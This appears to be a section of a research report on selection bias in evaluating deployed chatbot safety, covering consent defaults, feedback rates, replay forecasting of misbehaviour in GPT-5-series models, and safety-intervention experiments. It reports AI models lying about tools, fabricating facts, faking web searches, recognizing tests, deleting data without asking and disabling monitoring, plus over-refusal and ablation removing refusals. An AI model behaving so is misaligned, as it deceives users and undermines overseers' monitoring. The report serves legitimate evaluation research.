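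Some of the riskiest use enters the evaluation data whether or not the user agrees to general sharing. OpenAI's Trusted Access programmes give people access for sensitive work such as cybersecurity, and the company may use those sessions to strengthen its safeguards even when the account's sharing setting is off. Data from business and API customers enters only if the organization opts in. OpenAI uses this data partly to measure model quality, so a few willing organizations may stand in for all the others.

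### When the default changes

Before the autumn of 2025, Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* said the company trained on conversations only if users had explicitly opted in or reported them, or if its filters had flagged them. On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced a new setting. Existing users saw a pop-up and had until 8 October to choose, after which they had to make a selection to continue using Claude. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the change as one from opt-in to opt-out and notes that Anthropic may still process flagged and reported content from people who opt out. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such policies, quotes a version that lists advancing "AI safety research" among the purposes for using flagged conversations.

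Under the old rule, users who never looked at the settings stayed out of the data, but they are included if sharing is on by default. A pop-up that everyone must answer leaves few people who have never seen the question, though some will click through without reading it. Each change of rule replaces the equation for R in the causal model, so an adjustment a developer worked out under the old rule may fail under the new one.

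Suppose a change of default in the invented example raises the sharing rate from 80% to 90% in ordinary conversations and from 30% to 75% in at-risk ones. The unadjusted effect is now −0.69 points, closer to the true −0.78 than before. But a developer who keeps weighting by the old sharing rates (and divides by the total weight) will get −1.35, which is much further from the true effect than the unadjusted figure.

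Updating the rates fixes that. It is harder to notice when a variable that used to be sufficient stops being so, because nothing in the shared conversations would reveal it. In an earlier example, the only reason new users rarely opted in was that they hadn't found the setting, so holding account age fixed removed the bias. Once sharing is on by default, users who don't find the setting stay in the data, and users who opt out have to look for it. If they do so because of what they write about, account age is no longer sufficient, since harm and entry are still related among accounts of the same age.

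Anthropic's new rule also covers only new or resumed chats, so long-running conversations are probably over-represented among the included chats that began before the change.

Users can withdraw their data after the model responds, but the earlier opt-in graphs assume they make their data choices beforehand. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that turning the setting off keeps a user's previous chats out of future training, and deleting a chat does the same for that chat. OpenAI's opt-out applies only to new conversations. If a bad response prompts someone to delete the chat, the outcome influences entry (Y → R), and opted-in data then have the main problem of flagged data. A developer running a coin-toss experiment could at least compare how many chats users delete under each model without reading them.

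### What people say about opting out

Deletion may be common in emotionally sensitive conversations, where it matters most. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) surveyed people about privacy controls in emotional conversations with chatbots. Of those shown a control for deleting a conversation, 46% said they had used it to remove emotionally sensitive ones. Of those shown a training opt-out, 14% said they had used it in such conversations. These figures are self-reported, and the policies described above don't give the actual share of users who opt out, so the 14% shouldn't be used as an opt-out rate in a formula.

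Many users who share their data may not have chosen to. Users quoted in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) complain that the data-sharing setting is on by default and hard to find, and that OpenAI renamed it without anyone updating the guides.

Stated intentions are also a poor guide to behavior. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) observed a small group of students, four of whom opted out of training and five of whom kept sharing. One of the five said "I would opt out of this", then read the description and kept sharing. Another was happy to share because they had already removed most of the important details. That student's conversation would enter the data in censored form, and the model would have responded to the censored version too. The sample is too small to show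 how common either pattern is.

### What the logs show about feedback

The evidence on feedback is better because researchers can count it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant called Cider Chat for nine weeks. The users rated about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), in about 120 of 6,300 conversations (2%). Software developers at work may rate turns more or less often than other people, but any rate close to this is a problem. In the error formula from the section on other fields, the factor √((1 − p)/p) is 7 when 2% of conversations enter the data and 0.58 when 75% do, so the same correlation between entry and the size of the effect would produce twelve times as much error at 2%.

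In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) used two samples of Bing Copilot conversations, 100,000 drawn uniformly from US use and 100,000 that users had rated. They relied on the first for most of their analysis because they suspected strong selection bias in the second. They also used a language model to assess whether Copilot had completed each task. Activities with higher completion rates tended to have a higher share of positive ratings (a weighted correlation above 0.75), so ratings seem usable for ranking activities, but that doesn't make them usable for estimating how often something goes wrong.

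*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the model. The rate of moderate or severe cases was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% in those about health, and below 1% in those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. A sample with the wrong mix of topics will therefore give the wrong overall rate.

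Users gave such conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. They did so less often than average when they showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgement, probably because many of them said they regretted it. A developer who reads only thumbs-down conversations would thus tend to find the harms that users noticed but miss those in conversations they liked. Training that made a model less flattering could even change whether users give a conversation a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

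Sharma and colleagues also sampled more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that the share with these problems rose. They could not tell why, but changes in topic didn't explain all of the rise, because the share also rose within the high-risk topics. They suggest as one possible explanation that better models give users fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about, so personal conversations make up more of the feedback. This is a plausible real case of the model influencing who enters the data (X → R), as in the invented helpline example, and it could make a safer model look worse.

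### How much the filters miss

The corrections for flagging described earlier need the filter's error rates. The Anthropic pages above explain what happens to flagged conversations but don't give these rates.

The nearest published figure comes from Sharma and colleagues, who used a small model to discard irrelevant conversations before a larger one rated the rest. The screen kept almost 90% of the conversations that had a moderate or severe problem or a warning sign such as a user in distress. Because this research screen also set aside users with malicious intent, its miss rate of roughly 10% is weak evidence about a production filter built to catch those users. Even in the research screen, the miss rate could be much higher than 10% for people who only hint at distress.

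The results on recovery imply one advantage of flags that none of these sources discusses. Anthropic may analyse flagged conversations from people who opted out, so a developer with such a policy has some outcomes for users it otherwise can't study. Although these conversations are not typical of those users, the odds ratio among them is still correct if models were assigned at random and flagging depends only on whether a response is harmful. In the invented example, flagged conversations from opted-out users would give an odds ratio of 0.47 if training helps these users as much as others. The odds ratio would be 0.96 in the second possible world, where the new model fails to detect their hints of distress, so flags could help distinguish two worlds that look the same in opted-in data.

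I don't expect this to work well for mental health conversations. Anthropic's filters look for violations of its usage policy, and someone who gets a bad response in a crisis usually hasn't violated it. A filter may also miss the hints that the model misses. This approach seems more promising for misuse, which the filters were built to detect.

### Who volunteers

For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people to request their ChatGPT history under European data protection law and donate it. Donors needed at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days and received $5 for them. Of the 300, 61% were men, 44% were aged 25 to 34, and four were 65 or older. About 30% paid for ChatGPT Plus.

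The entry criteria alone make the donors unusual. Karnam and colleagues compared them with users in WildChat, a public dataset from a free chatbot service whose users know their conversations will be shared. Only 837 of WildChat's 2.6 million users, fewer than one in 3,000, met the same criteria. The donors' conversations were more than twice as long as those of even a sample of these heavy users, averaging 6.0 turns rather than 2.6.

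Some of that difference may come from the service and some from people holding back when they know others will read what they write. Donation largely avoids the second problem because most conversations took place before anyone asked for them. Donors could still delete a chat before requesting their data, and people with the most to hide can turn down the $5 offered for donating.

### Which causes of entry a developer can see

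The table gives the likely position of a developer with full access to its own logs, inferred from the policies and studies above.

| Route | Known | Possible to estimate | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent setting | The default, the date of any change, excluded plans and chat modes | How sharing varies with account age, country and amount of use | Why someone turned sharing off, and what they left out while it was on |
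| Feedback | Which responses users rated, and which model wrote them | How rating varies with topic and length | What users thought of the responses they didn't rate |
| Safety flag | The filter's rule and threshold | Its error rates, from a labelled random sample on both sides of the threshold | Harm that both the filter and the labellers miss |
| Volunteering | Entry criteria and payment | How volunteers differ from others in age, plan and amount of use | Why they agreed, and what they deleted first |

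Of the routes into the evaluation data, a developer understands the safety flag best because it wrote the rule, but the flag also distorts harm rates the most. For the consent setting, the unseen column contains what distinguishes the two possible worlds.

### What can be measured about people who withhold

The transport formula requires a developer to know how common each kind of conversation is among all users. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that Meta's policy offered no clear way to opt out, so few consumer conversations would be missing from the count at a company like Meta. Other developers have to get this information another way.

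Account details are the easiest to get. Anthropic's earlier privacy policy lists device type, time zone, approximate location and times of access as automatically collected, and Google records how often people use Gemini and keeps that record until they delete their accounts. These records don't depend on anyone sharing a conversation. They may not help much, given how little demographic adjustment helped in the Norwegian survey, and they contain even less about people who use a chatbot without signing in. When a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the parent may control the sharing setting, so the teenager's own traits may not explain the choice.

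The developer also needs the same details about the people in the data. Anthropic removes the user ID from feedback before using it and doesn't combine the feedback with the person's other conversations. This protects privacy, but the company may be unable to tell whether feedback comes mostly from new accounts. Attaching a few coarse labels, such as account age in years, before removing the ID would mostly solve this problem.

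Topic counts are more useful, and OpenAI already publishes some. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* breaks down the topics of ChatGPT messages by age group, type of first name and other traits, with data up to September 2026. But the methodology in OpenAI's *Data download*, which covers the period to December 2025, excludes users who opted out of training, users who say they are under 18, and deleted conversations. These counts describe users who share their data, so in the invented example they would put at-risk conversations at 4% instead of 10%, and the transport formula would return the uncorrected figure of −0.432.

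The result also depends on whether messages or conversations are counted. OpenAI samples messages, so a long conversation counts for more than a short one. If at-risk conversations were three times as long as ordinary ones, they could be 10% of conversations but 25% of messages. A developer who used the 25% to weight per-conversation effects would estimate an effect of −1.65 points.

Privacy protections can also hide small groups. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* describes how OpenAI, in its study of ChatGPT use, linked some data in a secure environment that returned results only for groups of at least 100 users. If one user in 300 were in a severe crisis, a developer working under such a limit would need about 30,000 users of a given age and country to get any results for those in crisis.

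Running the totals-only classifier suggested earlier on a random sample of all consumer conversations would be a better source. Sharma and colleagues did something close to this with 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, measuring the mix of topics and the rate of problems in each. If a sample like that includes people who opted out, it gives the deployment mix directly and a rough measure of the outcome. Company policies leave room for this. Google's privacy settings don't stop it from turning chats into anonymized data to improve its services, and Anthropic may anonymize or de-identify personal data for research or statistics. Neither statement shows that the company counts opted-out users' topics for evaluation, and some users would object if it did.

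The counting also has to happen before the conversations are deleted. Google keeps withheld chats for 72 hours and Anthropic's standard retention period is 30 days, though Anthropic may keep shared and rated conversations for five years. Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations for their historical analysis because the ordinary ones were gone. A developer that later improves its classifier can't recount the people who withheld, so it can correct errors in the old counts only if it labeled a random sample by hand while the conversations still existed.

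## Replaying real conversations to forecast deployment

Counting topics shows a developer what people talk about, but not how a new model would respond. Developers can estimate that by replaying real conversations with the new model, though only for users who share their data. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used replay to forecast misbehaviour in the Thinking models of the GPT-5 series. They measured the same kinds of misbehaviour in live traffic after release, so readers can see how far off the forecasts were.

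### The procedure

The first four steps produce a forecast and the fifth checks it:

1. The researchers draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, which forms the *opening*, and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next response to every opening.
3. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
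4. A grader model, following fixed instructions, labels each response for every known category of misbehaviour. The share it labels as misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader measures the same share in live conversations.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers left out employees' chats, requests from other companies' software and sessions with the coding agent Codex. They also left out users who don't share their data and made the other exclusions listed in the first section. They say their estimates best represent the traffic that remained.

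Because they sampled messages, the results are shares of responses and don't tell us how many people received a bad one.

The grader tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate, help with self-harm, or reinforcing a user's delusions. The other nine concern misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tools. All were rare in live use of GPT-5.4, ranging from about 2 per 100,000 responses for reasoning that mentioned being in an evaluation to 322 per 100,000 for presenting something as true when the model's reasoning indicated otherwise.

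### How close the forecasts came

To anticipate changes in disallowed content, OpenAI already used difficult prompts from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Where a live rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the difficult prompts. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were on extremism, where neither model failed on any prompt, so the test gave no direction. With smaller changes included, the gap narrows to 20 of 27 for replay and 16 of 27 for the difficult prompts.

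Predicting the size of a rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, with the worst errors roughly ten times as large. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
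| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools rose threefold, almost exactly as forecast. The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model does arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as if it had searched the web. This problem was forecast to nearly disappear, but it tripled, and the live rate was 21 times the forecast.

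Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that replay would beat the simplest forecast, which is that each rate stays the same as under the previous model. The results didn't support this. They penalized each forecast according to how improbable it made the observed counts. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). Calculator hacking accounts for most of the shortfall, and without it the two methods would have scored nearly the same.

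Replay had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, compared with 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is encouraging, because large changes matter most. But a developer can't use the result to decide when to trust a forecast, since nobody knows before release which rates will change that much.

A second registered hypothesis was that replay would predict rates better than the difficult prompts would. It did in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes. They had also revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the live rates used to check them.

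The reported correlation between forecast and live rates is 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and model. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others under every model, so any sensible forecast will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes nothing changes. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

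An audit of replayed conversations would have found one new kind of misbehaviour, calculator hacking, before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. That test was retrospective, and the behaviour was fairly common. OpenAI doesn't expect replay on this scale to measure failures that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and recommends adversarial testing for those.

### Two sources of error, two difference nodes

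A forecast for GPT-5.4 can be wrong because people bring it different conversations from those they brought to GPT-5.2, or because the replay doesn't reproduce live conditions, such as the model's tools, its settings and the software that generates its responses. After release, Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by also replaying GPT-5.4 on the openings of conversations from its own live traffic.

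| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replayed on its own openings, against GPT-5.4 live | The environment |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's openings, against GPT-5.4 replayed on its own | The openings |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's openings, against GPT-5.4 live | Both |

In a selection diagram, each source of error has its own difference node. With C for the opening, E for the environment, X for the model and Y for a harmful response, the diagram is

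S₁ → C → Y ← E ← S₂, with X → Y

The two populations are the replayed conversations and the live ones. S₁ marks a change in what people send the model, and S₂ marks a change in the conditions under which it responds.

The transport formula can correct the first error by weighting the replayed responses to match the new mix of openings. Nobody knows that mix before release, so the researchers suggest using the most recent traffic available. This weighting doesn't correct the second error, because the path from S₂ to Y doesn't pass through C.

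The largest errors came from reproducing the environment imperfectly. If the replay had reproduced it perfectly, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The environment error multiplies with this remaining error, so it must have contributed a factor of at least eight for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the live system, and they say they have since fixed it.

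Because a developer controls its own replay software, it can test that software at any time by replaying a deployed model on that model's own traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reported that this check gave a median error of 1.2-fold for disallowed content. But OpenAI's improvements had changed the pipeline so much since the previous release that the company could no longer fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5.

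Agents make the environment harder to reproduce. An agent may call tools hundreds of times, and each result may depend on files or websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' replies, using about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. A judge then saw a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%.

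### WildChat as a stand-in

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private logs, so Williams and colleagues tested whether they could use WildChat, a public dataset from a free chatbot service, instead. They took 100,000 random conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last response in each. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent ChatGPT conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a category 63.9% of the time.

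The extra error from using WildChat can't show how much it matters who volunteers. WildChat's users agreed to have their conversations published and ChatGPT's users mostly did not, but the WildChat conversations are also older. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, date them to between April 2023 and May 2024, two to three years before the traffic they stand in for. The researchers also note that people may not have volunteered their more sensitive conversations, and that everyone's use of chatbots has changed since.

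Age and consent are confounded here because every WildChat conversation is both older and more openly shared than every ChatGPT conversation in the comparison. In the diagram, two difference nodes point at the opening, and the data contain no case in which only one of them is active. WildChat also differed in its service, which offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so those models wrote the earlier responses in each WildChat opening.

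One result suggests that the age of the conversations and the type of service matter a good deal. Sheahan and Carroll identified six categories closely tied to tools and long tasks, including calculator hacking and lying about tools, where the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. People had hardly any conversations with AI agents in 2023, so they can't have been withholding many. Shame or privacy might keep people from volunteering conversations about subjects such as self-harm or emotional reliance, and for those categories the comparison can't separate that effect from the effects of age and service type.

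A third dataset could separate the effects of age and consent. Replaying ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, if any survive, would hold age roughly constant while consent varied. Replaying recent conversations from people who had agreed to publication would hold consent constant while age varied. Comparing groups that agreed to different terms would show how much the terms of consent matter, but neither group would include anyone who refused.

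WildChat seems better for ranking models than for estimating rates. Sheahan and Carroll had a judge look for misalignment in responses from models by several companies. For 11 of these models, they could compare the results with published scores from Petri, an automated auditing tool that generates its own scenarios. The two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models, so the ranking may depend little on which conversations researchers choose. But these models come from several generations and companies, and the effect of one piece of safety training is probably much smaller than the differences between them.

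### How often the conversations look like tests

Replay should also make models less likely to recognize a test, because real users wrote the openings. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that such recognition has already influenced alignment evaluation results. Williams and colleagues measured this recognition in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated for alignment, and searched for any reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee it.

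| Conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an evaluation | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Traditional evaluations | 98.9–100% | 0–26.8% | 0.84–76% |

Traditional evaluations were recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Live conversations that the classifier mistook for tests mostly involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

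The traditional evaluations in the table are mostly synthetic, which makes replay look a little better by comparison than it should. OpenAI notes that many of its usual tests also use real traffic and so avoid this problem. Comparing replay with live traffic is more useful. Models suspect a test at similar rates in both, though the rate is, oddly, slightly lower in replay. One commenter on a forum post about the study by Williams and colleagues suggests that failing tools make a model suspect a test, and that such failures are more common in live use.

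A model may be able to tell replay from live use even when the averages are similar, because a difference confined to at-risk conversations, a small share of the total, might barely change them. Later results for agents were worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. The judge also mistook Astra's simulated sessions for real ones only 42.6% of the time.

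This matches the earlier diagram in which training changes how readily a model recognizes a test (X → T). Astra might have behaved better in the replay partly because it suspected a test more often. OpenAI checked this by keeping only the tasks in which neither model's reasoning showed such awareness, and Astra's advantage remained. That is reassuring, but it amounts to holding T fixed, so the earlier cautions apply. A model may suspect a test without writing it in its reasoning, and the remaining tasks may not be typical.

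### From a rate to an effect

Williams and colleagues set out to forecast rates, not the effect of training. A developer could estimate that effect by subtracting the old model's live rate from the new model's forecast rate, but the estimate would include the whole error of the simulated environment. For calculator hacking, this method would give a fall of 9.3 per 100,000 responses, but the live rate rose by 24.2.

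Both models therefore have to respond afresh to the same openings. When OpenAI forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol, it compared a simulation of that model with a simulation of GPT-5.5, which it said removes confounders in its pipeline. It found two statistically significant changes. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and disallowed mental health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold of 10% and did not correct for testing several categories. With ten categories, chance alone would produce about one such result.

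How much of the simulated environment's error cancels depends on whether one expresses the effect as a ratio or a difference. Suppose a simulation halves every harm rate in the invented example. The old model's rate in deployment would appear to be 0.95% instead of 1.9%, and the new model's 0.56% instead of 1.12%. The ratio of the two rates would still be right, but the difference would shrink from −0.78 percentage points to −0.39. If the simulation distorted one model's rate more than the other's, for example because one model uses tools more, the ratio would be wrong too.

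Williams and colleagues list two replay rates for each pair of models, which appear to come from replaying both models, so the sizes of replayed and live changes can be roughly compared. Replay understated the size of ten of the twelve large changes whose direction it got right. For example, when GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, hate rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000 in replay, but from 17.8 to 39.0 in live traffic. Some understatement is expected, because these are the cases with the largest live changes, and chance tends to inflate the largest changes. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that replay gives the right size for an effect just because it gives the right direction.

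The clearest published comparison of two models on identical openings comes from OpenAI's release of Astra. Astra and Sol each continued the same 54,218 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. A monitor flagged serious misalignment, such as deleting data without asking or disabling a monitoring system, in 34 of Astra's sessions and 73 of Sol's. Astra's rate was 0.072 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval of about 0.03 to 0.11 if the flags are independent.

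In this report's notation, this estimates E[Y(1) − Y(0) | R=1], with two qualifications. First, X is the whole change from Sol to Astra, including greater capability, rather than a particular piece of safety training. Second, the monitor flagged misalignment based on the models' written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information, according to OpenAI's own tests. Flags could therefore have fallen partly because the monitor detected a smaller share of the misalignment.

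OpenAI selected these tasks from employees' work based on whether it could reconstruct the files involved, not on consent. The sample may be quite close to the target for predicting how Astra would behave inside the company. OpenAI warns against treating the result as a direct measure of safety outside the company, where people use the agent differently.

### What a single response leaves out

Replay changes only the next response. The old model wrote the earlier responses, and the user was replying to them. A new model that asks better questions or suggests a break would have led to a different conversation, so the diagram also needs an arrow from X to C. Replay captures the direct effect of training on a response but misses any effect that training has by changing the conversation leading up to it.

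The earlier example of conversation length shows how much this can matter. Among evaluation users, 40% of conversations with the old model were long, and training reduced that to 10%. If the new model responds to the old model's openings, 40% of them are still long, and its harm rate is 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 4% = 1.9%. Harm therefore appears to fall by 1.1 points, from 3%. The true fall among these users was 2.15 points, and replay leaves out the part that came from keeping conversations short, which was about half. Replay can also make a model look safer than it is, because a model that is pleasant in every response might still draw people into longer and riskier conversations.

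Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve forecasts. Their forecasts from conversation openings were off by up to 2.5-fold, and that error includes any effect of changes GPT-5.4 had made to conversations by one to three weeks after its release. Both results suggest that leaving out such changes had a modest effect for these models and categories. Neither result is much evidence about training meant to change how whole conversations develop, or about habits that users form over months.

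For mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI also runs tests in which a simulated user reacts to what the model writes, because some problems emerge only over a long exchange. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, so these tests can compare models but can't measure how often harm occurs in deployment. Randomly assigning live users to models would capture their real reactions, but it would also expose some of them to whichever model is worse.

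### The users whose conversations nobody replayed

Williams and colleagues used data from users who agreed to share it, both to make their forecasts and to measure the live rates they checked them against. Their study therefore tests transport from one model's consenting users to the next model's consenting users, but not from consenting users to everyone else.

In the invented example, even a perfect forecast for opted-in users would not establish the harm rate across all users. A developer who replays opted-in conversations would forecast a harm rate of 0.93% for the new model, and would measure 0.93% among opted-in users after release. Both figures would be the same whether the rate across all users was 1.12% or 1.54%, as in the second possible world, where people who only hint at distress opt out.

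The general theorems imply that replay simplifies the problem in one respect, though none of these sources makes this claim. A model responds to the text of the opening and to its environment, including anything it remembers from other chats, but has no access to the user's reasons for opting out. Once the opening and environment are fixed, a fresh response is independent of whether the user shares data. The difference node for consent therefore points at the opening and not at the response. For example, if a user hints at distress in the opening, replaying that text would show how the new model handles the hint.

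The developer still lacks the texts. If everyone who hints has opted out, positivity fails, and if a few have opted in, the developer has to find out how much weight to give their openings. The argument also covers only harm that a grader can judge from the text. The same response might be harmless to a novelist and dangerous to someone in crisis who wrote the same words.

Williams and colleagues mention privacy updates among the events that could change which conversations are available to replay. If a change of default brings new people into the data, a forecast from the old pool may be wrong even if neither the model nor its users have changed. A developer could mistake this error for a failure of replay, but could learn from it about the people who had been missing.

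OpenAI could test part of the missing step without waiting for such a change. Its opt-out applies only to new conversations, so the company may still hold usable conversations from people who later turned sharing off. It could forecast the harm rates in those conversations using only people who kept sharing, and compare the forecast with the rates found by replaying them. A large gap would be direct evidence that consent matters for the harm in question. The test would still miss people who opt out on their first day or switch to temporary chats at their worst moments, so a small gap would be weaker evidence that consent doesn't matter.

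## Experiments on safety interventions in selected samples

A sample of willing users gives the wrong average effect only if safety training affects some conversations more than others. Experiments that compare a model with and without a safety intervention can show how large those differences are. But each experiment has its own selection problem, because researchers chose the prompts or recruited the participants.

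### How much effects vary

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four open models with copies that no longer tend to refuse. To make such a copy, engineers find a direction in the model's internal activity that accompanies refusals and remove it from the weights. The researchers sent both versions harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process, in English and five other languages. A judge model picked the more helpful response. The *safety cost* in a language is roughly how often the judge preferred the modified copy. They used a separate set of requests, designed to draw harmful responses, to measure how much the safety behaviour reduces harm.

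| Model | Fall in unsafe responses, English (points) | Fall in unsafe responses, other languages (points) | Extra safety cost outside English, average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22.5 | 16.8 to 25.1 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.4 | 56.8 to 61.3 | +10.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.4 | 76.2 to 79.1 | +19.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.1 | 65.1 to 72.4 | −10.3 |

For most of these models, a developer with too many English speakers in its evaluation data would get the reduction in harm about right but could be badly wrong about the loss of helpfulness. Gemma's loss of helpfulness on these borderline requests is 17.5% in English and averages 36.8% in the other languages. If 90% of such requests in the evaluation data were in English, but only half of those in deployment, the developer would estimate a loss of 19% when the actual loss was 27%. Reweighting by language could fix this, since the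 share of requests in each language is easy to measure.

Yoon and colleagues say that most of the other languages pay a "double penalty" of weaker protection and higher cost. The higher cost is clear for Gemma and Qwen2.5, but their gaps in protection are only a few points and don't always favour English. I also doubt their explanation for Qwen3, that its safety behaviour fails to engage outside English, since it still cut unsafe responses by 65 to 72 points in those languages.

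The gap between languages also depends on how risky a request looks. In a repeat of the comparison with 300 ordinary instructions, Gemma's extra penalty outside English fell from 19.3 points to 6.2, and Qwen2.5's disappeared. So a developer would need to know how common each combination of language and risk is. Applying the 19.3 points to all non-English traffic would greatly exaggerate the penalty.

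Removing refusals from a finished model isn't quite the same as never training it for safety. Yoon and colleagues therefore trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model on 80,000 examples each. The versions shared 60,000 examples, and the rest were English safety data for one and ordinary instructions for the other. This is about as close as a published experiment comes to comparing X=1 with X=0. The safety cost was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages, the same reversed pattern as in the larger Qwen3. Nobody has run this check on Gemma or Qwen2.5, where the safety cost is higher outside English.

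Developers' system cards suggest that age and the way people reach a model may also be effect modifiers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra applies age-appropriate limits to users under 18 more consistently than its predecessor. In 2026, Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models had become worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and largely addressed this by changing the standing instructions on claude.ai. People who use these models through another company's product may not get those instructions. If the evaluation data also omit their conversations, results from claude.ai would make the new models look safer for these users than they are.

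### What results on difficult cases can support

OpenAI's October 2025 update had very uneven effects even among difficult cases. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of responses that did not break its content policies rose by 65 percentage points for mental health, but only from 78.0% to 79.1% for threatening hate. For extremism, it fell from 93.3% to 92.5%.

The company built these tests around cases its existing models handled badly, which tends to favour a new model. Suppose the old model always fails on 1% of openings and the new one always fails on a different 1%. Training has not changed the overall failure rate, but on a test made from the old model's failures, the rate drops from 100% to zero. Getting fresh responses from both models helped with chance failures in replayed flagged conversations, but it doesn't help here because these failures are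 repeatable. The developer would have to collect difficult cases regardless of which model fails on them.

OpenAI also estimated the change in real traffic for the three areas that the update targeted. The table compares those estimates with the decreases calculated from OpenAI's difficult tests.

| Area | Fall in failures, difficult tests | Fall in failures, real traffic | Share of all messages |
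|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 89% | 65% | 0.01% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | about 80% | 0.03% |

The difficult tests gave a larger fall in two areas and a slightly smaller one in the third, so no single correction factor converts one set of results into the other. Clinicians also rated responses to difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones, but this was a different comparison, between the new model and GPT-4o, an older model. The clinicians disagreed with each other on roughly a quarter of ratings.

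None of these percentages is an average effect on all users. Even if every message suggesting psychosis or mania had previously received a bad response, a perfect fix would have lowered the share of bad responses across all messages by only 0.01 percentage points. For all three areas together, the largest possible reduction is 0.09 points.

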